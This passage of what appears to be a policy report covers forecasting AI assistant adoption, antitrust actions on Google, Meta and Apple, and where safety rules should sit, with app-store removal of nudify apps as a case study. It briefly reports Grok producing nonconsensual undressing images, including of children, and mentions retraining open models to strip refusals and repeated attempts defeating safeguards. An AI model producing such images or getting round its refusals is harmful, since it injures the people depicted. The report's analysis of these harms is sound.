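A similar gap appeared among consumers. The researchers counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have trouble finding the good ones, and the data don't show which. If people have trouble finding good apps, a prominent place in an app store becomes more valuable as software gets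 cheaper to make.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these workers, 51.8% had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the past week. The recent users reported spending 3.8% less time working, but those who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly used the saved time to rest during working hours. So even a correct forecast of AI use would not be enough to predict output.

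When AI use rises after a platform adds an AI tool, distribution can also be only one of several causes. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained classifier to estimate that, by the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions by American developers on GitHub. The share jumped soon after the preview of GitHub Copilot, which worked inside editors that developers already had, but it also jumped after the release of ChatGPT, which came as a separate website. Because the second jump followed a product without that built-in distribution, distribution may not explain all of the first.

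### Making the forecast and checking it

A useful forecast specifies a population, a kind of use, a period and a data source. "AI will spread rapidly through phones" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable forecast would be "In the second quarter of 2028, 55% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 will say they used generative AI for work in the past week." Brand share and the delay before users get a new capability need separate forecasts, because a platform can greatly affect either without bringing in any new users.

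A forecaster should first extend the survey trend under several possible ceilings, assuming that platforms do nothing new. The forecaster can then add the platform's effect as a separate term with its own range, which should include zero in rich countries. Past growth already includes the effects of earlier launches, so adding all of a platform's users to the trend would count many of them twice.

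A forecaster needs four numbers for the platform term: how many devices are eligible, how fast owners install updates, how many people try the assistant, and how many still use it every week after twelve weeks. The most valuable input is the share of those regular users who had not used an assistant before. Companies almost never publish this figure, but a survey could measure it. The forecaster should also record when each feature reached each country, language and device, along with the dates of major model releases, to avoid crediting a new default with the effect of a better model. For workplaces, hours of use are more informative than the number of seats.

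National totals will rarely show whether the platform term was right. In the funnel above, the launch added 22 million regular users, or 1.8% of the 1.2 billion people with an eligible device. Within a couple of years, the uncertainty about the ceiling is larger than that effect. Comparing eligible people with otherwise similar ineligible people could detect the effect, but a good chance of detecting it would require roughly 12,000 people in each group.

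The forecaster should say in advance what result would count against the platform effect. Suppose the forecast was 1.8 points. If the comparison a year after launch gives 0.2 points, with a plausible range of −0.4 to 0.8, the forecast overstated the effect. If the range were −2 to 3, the study would be too small to show whether the forecast was wrong. If a gap appears after three months but is gone after two years, the platform sped up adoption without raising the level it eventually reached. And if equal shares of both groups use some assistant every week, but more of the eligible group use the platform's own, the launch moved people between brands, and its users should be counted only in the forecast of brand share.

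## How have competition authorities treated the distribution of AI assistants?

Competition authorities fear that a company that dominates one market will use its distribution to win the next one. For this reason, a US court has limited Google's deals for Gemini, and the European Commission has ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp. A related European rule is central to the dispute over Siri AI's absence from iPhones in the EU.

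### How dominance could carry over to AI

Suppose that nearly everyone in a country uses one messaging app, and its owner also makes an AI assistant. If the owner blocks other assistants from the app, it is using one market to win another, which lawyers call leveraging. The makers of the other assistants lose a cheap way to reach people. With fewer users, they earn less, find it harder to raise money and learn less about what people want, so their products improve more slowly. A court might eventually rule the block illegal, but by then the rivals may have closed down.

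The argument is much weaker if rivals can easily reach people in other ways. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a platform of its own, so some companies can survive losing access to one app. The loss would do more harm to smaller assistants, which few people would search for by name.

A dominant company may also want to control a new product to protect its old one. Microsoft fought Netscape partly to protect Windows. Google has a similar reason to worry about chatbots, since someone who asks ChatGPT a question may not search for the answer on Google.

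### Why a search case came to cover AI assistants

The U.S. government sued Google over its search defaults in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Google in 2024 and chose the remedies in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on September 2. On December 5, he issued the *Final Judgment* (2025) and a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explaining the remedies' exact terms.

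No witness at the first trial in the Google search case described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the spring 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote that by then the case was as much about preventing Google's dominance from extending into AI as about reviving competition in search.

Google objected that AI assistants belonged to a different market and had played no part in its offense. Mehta answered with a test from the Microsoft case, which allows a remedy to cover a new technology if it does a similar job to the products in the original case and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. In 2002 a court had extended the remedies against Microsoft to server software, although the trial had focused on products such as Netscape's browser.

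Like search engines, chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. Mehta cited testimony from Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, as evidence that they could weaken Google. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He also thought AI companies had a better chance than existing search engines of competing with Google to be Safari's default.

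The two sides then disagreed about which AI products to cover. The government's definition covered anything that used generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrow categories that might have left out everything except mobile apps. The judgment defines a "GenAI Product" as any software, service or feature that uses generative AI and whose main functions include using public information for "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics". This clearly includes Gemini and ChatGPT but presumably excludes tools that only draft emails.

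### The new limits on deals for Gemini

Few companies outside China could sell an Android phone without Google's app store, which gives Google bargaining power over phone makers. The judgment bars Google from requiring them to take Gemini to get the app store or any other Google app. Google also may not withhold payments or licenses from a phone maker or wireless carrier for installing a rival assistant.

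Google can still pay for placement, but it has to buy each placement separately. For example, it can pay Samsung to open Gemini when people hold down a phone's side button. It can't make that payment depend on Gemini also being the default in Samsung's browser, or on what Samsung does with any other phone, even one of the same model. Similar rules apply to Google's deals with Apple and with browser makers.

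Google asked for looser rules for Gemini than for search. Mehta pointed out in the December opinion that Google's proposal would have let it offer a phone maker Google Maps only if the company also took Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. Mehta had seen no evidence that Microsoft did this, and wrote that in any case the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

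Any deal in which Google pays for preinstallation or default placement must also end within a year. Google had proposed longer deals that its partners could leave annually. Mehta preferred a fixed end because partners had tended to renew their old deals without seriously considering anyone else. With an expiry date, a company such as OpenAI knows when to make an offer, but it still has to compete with Google's offer, which Google can fund from its search profits.

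The lawsuit had some effect before Mehta ordered anything. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, Google wrote to three of its Android partners to waive contract terms that had restricted them from installing and promoting rival assistants. The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, so it will cover products that don't exist yet, as long as they fit the definition.

### Search data for AI companies

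Google must also share data with "qualified competitors", which have to show that they plan to compete with it in search or search advertising. Mehta expects these to include OpenAI, Microsoft and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Qualified competitors will get a list of the web pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam. They will also get some of the user-behavior data Google uses to rank results. Google can charge only what it costs to supply the data, and does not have to reveal its algorithms.

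Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years. They can use these results for up to 40% of their American searches in the first year, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own search technology.

Google's results could help a new AI assistant answer questions about events too recent to be in its training data, before its maker has built a good search engine. Mehta agreed with Google that competitors should not use the licensed results to train their models.

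The user data may help less, because Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would barely improve Bing. Their estimate may not apply to chatbots, which need to do more than rank web pages.

Google and the Justice Department are still arguing over the details of the remedies order. Google has told Judge Mehta's court that the government is demanding more than the order was meant to require, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

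### What Mehta refused to order

The government also asked Mehta to stop Google from paying for default placement at all. In the September opinion, he accepted much of the argument for a ban, because the payments give Apple and others a strong reason to keep things as they are. But he thought a ban might backfire. Apple would probably keep Google as its default because it considered Google the best search engine, and Google would save the billions it now pays. Smaller companies could lose income they depend on, and Mozilla testified that this might put Firefox out of business.

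Mehta also cited the simulation by Allcott and colleagues in which making Bing the default everywhere left consumers much worse off. That result is relevant to search but is a poor guide to AI assistants, because fewer people are likely to strongly prefer one assistant over another.

He also allowed payments because companies that could threaten search were spending or raising hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, which gave him hope that Google would not outbid them for distribution. He said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

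Mehta would not make Google sell Chrome because the company had not used its ownership of the browser to break the law. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser relies so heavily on Google's systems that he expected it to get worse under a new owner. The government's own expert predicted that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to Google's rivals.

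The judge rejected choice screens partly because he thought courts should avoid dictating product design. He also saw no proof that the screens increase competition between search engines. Their small effect in Europe is consistent with that view, but their larger effect in Russia is less so.

In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, antitrust scholar Douglas Melamed (2025) agrees with the refusal to break up Google and finds that most of the remedies fit the offense well, but he criticizes inconsistencies in how the September decision ended the default deals.

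Critics can reply that Google doesn't need an exclusive deal for Gemini when it can build Gemini into Search. AI Mode, which runs on Gemini models, gained its users through Google's own search engine, and the judgment doesn't prevent that. The government asked for a ban on Google favoring its own products, but Mehta refused because the government had never tried to prove in this case that such favoritism was illegal.

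Mehta was also not convinced that dominance in search had given Google much of an advantage in AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, this seemed to be a major obstacle to tougher measures. He found, for example, that Gemini was not clearly more factually accurate than other chatbots. But a company can gain users through distribution without having the best product. Gemini's audience has roughly tripled since the remedies hearing, so the advantage may look larger today.

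### Where the appeals stand

The U.S. Department of Justice presented Mehta's remedies decision as a victory in *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, but the government has since appealed for stronger remedies. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that without a ban on payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

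Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling itself. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google argues that it won by competing on the merits and that such competition can never break antitrust law. If Google succeeds, the limits on its Gemini deals will presumably disappear too, because they are remedies for what it did in search and Mehta did not find that it had distributed Gemini illegally.

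Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, so the appeals court has not yet heard the case.

### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

Until recently, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, through a connection that Meta provides for businesses. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose AI assistants from this connection, and the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026. The main exception in Europe was Italy, where the national competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the ban.

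The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025 and warned in February that it might intervene. In March Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said rivals could not afford the fee (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She accused Meta of trying to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out the others.

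On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was an interim measure, a temporary order that applies while the investigation continues. To issue one, the Commission needs evidence of a violation "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition, but it does not have to prove that the company broke the law. It had last used this power in 2019. The order will last until the case ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

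Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about OpenAI, which could surely afford some fee, but it is less persuasive about a start-up that competes with Meta's own free assistant. Ribera gave no figures for the fee, so outsiders can't judge whether a lower one would have solved the problem.

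Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected both arguments (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). ChatGPT's success outside WhatsApp supports Meta's first argument, at least for the largest assistants. The order requires little engineering, since Meta only has to return to its earlier practice.

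The ban and the fee kept rivals from using WhatsApp freely for about five months, if Meta met the deadline. Researchers could use that period to study whether access to WhatsApp affects how many people use AI. If some rivals kept serving Italians while the ban applied in Spain, researchers could compare the two countries. If the rivals lost users in Spain but the total number of people using any assistant there did not fall, that would suggest the ban mainly moved people from one assistant to another.

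### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let other companies' products work with the iPhone as well as its own do. Apple decided not to launch Siri AI on European iPhones under that condition, though nobody ordered it to withhold the assistant.

The day after Apple blamed the Commission for the delay, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the law stopped Apple from introducing new products, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* (2026). He said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months.

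Both sides may be partly right. The law does not forbid Siri AI, but it makes an early launch less attractive, because Apple can't keep the assistant's special access to the phone for itself while it works out how to share that access safely. Apple launched in most other countries first, rather than launching where the law applies and risking a fine, or waiting everywhere until rivals could have the same access.

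In 2024 Apple also blamed the Digital Markets Act when it held back its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from iPhones in the EU. They arrived there about five months after their American launch. Siri AI could take longer, given that Apple asked for 18 months.

The Commission has applied the same rule to Google's Android. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify which of the phone features used by Gemini must also be open to rival assistants. Separate proceedings covered the search data Google has to share in Europe, including whether AI chatbot makers can have it. Google answered that Android was already open and that more rules could harm privacy and security. Gemini was already available on European Android phones, so these proceedings concern only what its rivals can do there.

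### Do these measures slow the spread of AI?

Siri AI is the clearest case of a competition rule helping to delay an AI assistant's launch. Some iPhone owners will wait longer for a new version of Siri, but they can still download ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The delay will reduce the number of people who use AI only if Siri AI would have attracted people who ignore those apps. Comparing British and Irish iPhone owners could show how many such people there are.

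For now, European iPhone owners get neither Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, nor rival assistants with the same access to the phone. The law requires Apple to share only what its own products can use, so Apple has less to share while it withholds Siri AI. Europeans might eventually gain from the delay if it leads to several assistants that can all work closely with the phone.

The measures against Google and Meta do not appear to have delayed any launch. They most likely affect each assistant's share of users. WhatsApp users already had Meta AI, so reopening WhatsApp to other assistants increases the total number of AI users only if some people will try ChatGPT or Luzia there but would not use Meta AI or download a separate app. Similarly, if a phone maker replaces Gemini with another assistant, its customers still get one assistant by default.

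Competition could speed up adoption in the long run by keeping companies in business that later make better or cheaper assistants. This is the best argument for acting early, but nobody has measured the effect for AI. A ban on payments for distribution could also slow adoption. Phone companies testified in the Google case that Google's payments help them subsidize phones, so a ban might make phones more expensive and leave some people with older ones that can't run the newest assistants.

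The speed of enforcement also matters. The Commission took less than eight months from Meta's change of policy to order it reversed. The American case began more than six years ago and is still on appeal, and in that time AI assistants grew from almost no users to more than a billion. Temporary orders are better suited to a market that changes this fast, but authorities have to issue them before they know whether the conduct was illegal or did any harm.

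## Should safety rules target AI models or the places where people get them?

The best target for a safety rule depends on the risk. Rules for app stores can keep harmful products away from people who wouldn't look hard for them, but they do little about skilled attackers, models that anyone can copy, or systems that never leave a laboratory. Rules for model developers cover more of these cases, but they may not cover what other people build with a model after its release.

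### Four tests for choosing where to act

Safety regulators, like competition authorities, can act at any link in the chain from developer to user. To compare the links, they need to know how much risky use passes through each one, whether the company that controls it can see and change the behavior, how easily people can bypass it, and how much lawful use a rule there would prevent.

The first three tests combine into a rough estimate:

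share of harmful use prevented = s × b × (1 − w)

Here s is the share of harmful use that passes through the point, b is the share of that use the company can find and block, and w is the share of blocked use that moves elsewhere. Suppose 60% of the harmful images people make in a country come from apps in the two main app stores, the stores can block 70% of that use, and half of the blocked use moves to websites. The rule then prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, of the harm. If 90% of the blocked use moved to websites, it would prevent only about 4%.

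The hardest number to find is usually w, because people who go elsewhere disappear from the records of the company that blocked them.

Judging a safety rule means weighing the harm it prevents against the lawful use it blocks. A ban on every photo editor would stop more harmful images than a ban on editors without a nudity filter, but it would also stop people from retouching their holiday pictures.

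### The case for rules on models

A few companies train the most capable models, and many products depend on those models. If a developer trains its model to refuse a dangerous request, the refusal carries over to the phone apps, websites and office software that use the model, unless someone removes it. A regulator can also act before release, when nobody outside the company has the model.

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of safety rules that target models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw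 it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A regulator without the power to evaluate models has to rely on the developer's account of them. It is too early to say whether these powers have made models safer.

A model-level rule does well on the four tests when the model runs only on the developer's servers, because all use passes through those servers and the developer can change how the model behaves for everyone. People can avoid the rule by using another model, so the rule is less useful when the alternatives are good. The loss of lawful use can be small if the developer blocks a narrow kind of request, or very large if the Commission withdraws a model that millions of people use for ordinary work.

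### What developers' tests can miss

A developer can test only what it expects people to do with its model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this is a growing weakness because more improvement now comes from outside the base model. They describe three main sources of such gains:

- Inference gains come from letting a model do more computing when it answers. With one such technique, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.
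- Systems gains come from tools, instructions and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gains come from giving a model something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special hardware. They are hard to estimate, since few outsiders can see the assets.

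Legal thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the thresholds in the EU, Britain and the United States (the American one is no longer in force) and finds that none imposes duties for computing done after training. In his example, a capability takes 10²⁶ calculations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. The second model would be well under the EU's threshold, even though it could do the same thing.

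Goemans and colleagues consider the obvious reply, which is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it. Big Sleep, for example, depended on a strong model. They accept that the most dangerous capabilities may still appear first in the best models, but argue that cheaper improvements increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep testing models after release. It is not a reason to stop testing them beforehand, and the paper doesn't propose that. (Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with model-level rules.)

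The paper also offers little support for regulating app stores. It suggests adding rules for cloud providers, autonomous agents, organizations that develop AI, and companies that build unusually capable systems. An app-store reviewer is even less likely than the model's developer to notice that new software has made a model much better at hacking.

### When a rule on app makers backfires

Moving all responsibility away from the model developer can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. A developer makes a general-purpose AI and chooses how much to invest in safety. A second company adapts it into a product and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

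In a simplified version with equal shares, let d be the level of safety the developer reaches and S the safety of the finished product. The profits are:

developer's profit = S − d²

app maker's profit = S − (S − d)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1, and earns 0.75. If the government requires the app maker, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.9, the developer can stop investing in safety because the app maker will have to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit then rises to 0.9, the app maker's falls to 0.09, and the product's safety falls to 0.9.

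If the government instead requires the developer to reach 0.55 and the finished product to reach 1.1, safety rises to 1.1 and both companies earn about 0.80. Each company can invest more because it knows the other must also invest more.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. That is plausible for a medical chatbot, whose users want correct answers, but much less so for an app that people use to humiliate someone else, since the person harmed is not the customer. With such an app, it might be that neither company has a commercial reason to invest in safety, so even a weak rule could help.

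### What happened when app stores removed deepfake apps

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show real people naked or in sexual situations, usually without their consent. The apps that make them are a good test of rules that target the places where people get AI, because Apple and Google have long banned these apps from their stores.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps it found on pictures of women who don't exist. According to its report *Broken Promises*, 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store could show the women naked or in very little clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. People had downloaded them 705 million times, but many were general photo and video editors, and most people presumably installed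 them for something else.

The group sent its list to Apple and Google. Apple then said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. Some developers also fixed their products. The Polish maker of one dress-up app released an Android version with stronger filters on the day it replied to the group.

A store can act within days once somebody else has found the apps, but it approved all of them in the first place and takes a commission of up to 30% on what their users spend. By April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* had reported that the stores' own search results and ads led people to such apps, and that 31 of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors. Keeping such apps out of ads and search suggestions might reduce their use even before anyone removes them.

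A more systematic study suggests why the stores miss so many. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched for "face swap", collected 420 apps, and tested the 155 that let users combine any two pictures. They tried to put four clothed people's faces on naked bodies, using AI-generated images of men and women with light and dark skin. They rated an app unsafe if all four attempts worked and safe if none did.

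| Result | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |
| Partly safe | 7 of 85 (8%) | 9 of 70 (13%) |
| Safe | 10 of 85 (12%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

Of the 155 apps, 109 were unsafe, and none of those advertised this in its store description. An app's popularity, terms of service and privacy policy didn't indicate whether it was safe either, so a reviewer has to try the app to find out.

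Three university researchers tested 155 apps by hand, so the app stores' owners, two of the richest companies in the world, could surely do the same from time to time. The 30 safe apps could still swap faces, so a store could require a working nudity filter without banning face-swap apps. The filter would block some legal images, such as those made with the subject's consent, but people could still make the jokes and film scenes that these apps advertise.

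The gap in app safety between Google's and Apple's stores may be due to policy. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no such specific rule. But this comparison covers only two stores, and their apps may differ in other ways. Even if the rule explains the whole gap, most of the apps on Google Play were still unsafe, so a written policy achieves little unless someone checks that apps follow it.

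App stores can act against foreign developers more easily than national governments can. Only 3 of the 70 Android apps came from American developers, and many of the rest came from India, China and Vietnam. A US regulator would struggle to fine all the developers, but Google can keep their apps off Android's main store. A rule based on training compute would probably miss these apps too, because face-swapping software long predates today's large models and needs far less computing than the EU's threshold.

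### What people could still reach on the web

Removing an app doesn't remove the websites that do the same thing. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) notes that nudification tools typically run as web apps or through the messaging service Telegram. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* traced 4,431 ads on Meta's platforms to 13 websites and 6 apps. These counts don't measure how many people used each site, but they show that app stores are only part of the market.

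Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, divide the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, which include not only app stores but also search engines, advertising platforms, payment processors and the sites where developers share models. They worry that governments and companies act against one app or site at a time while another takes its place.

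Websites provide some evidence of this. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish such images. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other sites over the following months. It estimates what would have happened to each site's deepfake section without these events by combining data from other pornographic sections of the same site that had followed a similar path beforehand.

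The deepfake section of one site had about 737 more posts a week than this estimate, and a section for requests on the message board 4chan had about 3,300 more. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers sampled there, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved rather than stopped. Their data clearly don't show a decline, but some of the growth may have been unrelated to the law or the shutdown. Image generators were improving quickly, which would have increased posts in deepfake sections without affecting the others. On one site, the increase also began before the House vote. The people who post on these forums are also unusually committed, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a teenager does when an app disappears from the store.

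For casual users, w may be much lower. Someone who finds a free app with a reassuring age rating in a familiar store might not go looking for a website that asks for payment. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people used the apps before removal and how many of them visited nudification websites afterwards, not just how many apps were removed.

### San Francisco's demand

San Francisco first targeted the websites that create nonconsensual deepfake nudes. In August 2024 the city sued the owners of some of the most popular ones, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024). By June 2025 ten sites had shut down, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites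 that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, turned to the app stores, demanding that Apple remove eight apps that make fake nude images of people and that Google remove five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*, 2026). Chiu relied on a California law against knowingly or recklessly helping people make these images, and gave the companies 28 days to respond. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

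The city argues that Apple and Google are more than bystanders because they process the payments and take a share. That argument may fail in court. Daffalla and colleagues think the stores are largely protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others do on them. The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove an image within 48 hours of a complaint, but it probably doesn't cover a store that offers the software rather than the images. The EU is trying a more direct approach. As of May 2026, it had provisionally agreed to ban apps made for this purpose, along with general image tools that lack safeguards against it.

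A win for San Francisco would directly affect only the 13 apps on its list, while the face-swap study found 109 unsafe apps with a single search term. A duty to test apps would cover many more of them than a series of letters would, and it wouldn't depend on a city official finding each one.

### Why Grok was different

In December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that others had posted. Grok produced as many as 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, according to an estimate cited by Daffalla and colleagues, and some of the images showed children.

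US senators and women's groups called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Apple privately warned Grok's developer but did not remove the app. X first limited the image feature to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. We can't tell how much Apple's warning contributed to these changes, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California were investigating at the same time.

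Removing X from the app stores would have disrupted a lot of lawful use, since people also read news and talk to friends there, and they could still have used Grok through X's website. Musk's company controlled the model, the chatbot and the social network, so it could change what Grok did on phones and on the web at once. A duty on that company does better on all four tests than a duty on the app stores, although the threat of removal may have encouraged the company to act.

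The company also has to be willing to act. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers reported sexual images on X as nonconsensual. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported for copyright infringement. X could evidently remove images when it had a strong enough legal reason.

### Age checks in app stores

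Lawmakers also want app stores to check users' ages. The App Store Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would let parents give the store their child's age when they set up a phone. The store would then block unsuitable apps, and anyone under 18 would need a parent's consent to use the store. Supporters say children can easily get past separate checks in dozens of apps, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*. A single check would also spare families from giving proof of age to every developer.

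Safety rules for app stores would work best with companion chatbots and other apps that children find there. They would do less about assistants that children can reach without installing an app, such as in a browser, or can use on a school laptop or a parent's phone.

A store also needs to know which apps are suitable for the user's age, and its ratings are often wrong. One app that removed a woman's clothes in the January tests was rated 9 and up in Apple's store, so even a perfect age check would have let a ten-year-old install it.

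Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, doubts that the app stores' review process is adequate. He cites figures showing that Apple's reviewers spend about 13 minutes on each app and Samsung's about six, and he says Samsung's reviewers usually don't open the app. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and media at the London School of Economics, thinks companies are passing the responsibility to one another because none of them wants to take on the legal risk or inconvenience its users.

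Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, takes the opposite view. He objects that age checks invade the privacy of adults as well as children, and that people lie about their age anyway. The severity of the privacy problem depends on the design, since a parent who enters a birth year reveals much less than an adult who has to upload a passport. The EU favors an official app for proving age, which gives Apple and Google a smaller role but requires people to trust the government's system.

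Blocking a general-purpose assistant for everyone under 18 would also stop children from using it for homework or language practice. It would be better to have the store pass the user's age group to the assistant's developer and make the developer responsible for adjusting the assistant to suit it. The store can only allow or block the whole app, while the developer can turn off sexual role-play for a 14-year-old and leave algebra help on, both in the app and on its website.

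### Four risks and where to act on them

Distribution-level rules are strongest against **mass consumer harm**. Daffalla and colleagues cite reports of sexual deepfakes in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. Much of this harm comes from people with no technical skill who use whatever is easy to find. A rule that stops half of them is worth having even if the rest go elsewhere. App stores are a good place to act when the products come from many small developers whom regulators can't easily reach. When one large company makes the product, as with Grok or ChatGPT, regulators should go to that company first, because it can fix the app and the website together.

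**Misuse by a few skilled people** hardly involves app stores. Someone who plans to break into a bank's network can connect to a model through its developer's programming interface, or run one on rented computers. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an espionage system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could look for suspicious activity in its accounts, but Apple and Google would have seen none of it through their app stores.

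Partial protection is also less effective against skilled people, because they keep trying. If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Developers therefore need to detect repeated attempts and close the account, as well as refuse each request. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, but Goemans and colleagues concede that closer monitoring raises serious privacy problems and may not be practical. Such measures also hinder security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as attackers.

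**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, are harder still. The developer has complete control until release, but can't recall the copies afterwards, and users can retrain a model to remove its refusals. Ding and colleagues report that people have modified open image models to make tens of thousands of variants designed for sexual deepfakes.

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face, so safety rules could target those sites. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came with an acceptable-use policy, and developers usually have no practical way to enforce one. Hugging Face could remove a variant made for abuse, which would deter casual users and barely affect anyone else. But a skilled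 person needs only one copy, and can get it from someone who has already downloaded it. For the most serious risks, the best time to act is therefore before release. Once a model is out, governments have to protect the potential targets, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Delaying the release of an open model keeps it from lawful users as well as attackers. These users include researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own computers. A delay is easier to justify for a model that could help make a biological weapon than for one that could write spam.

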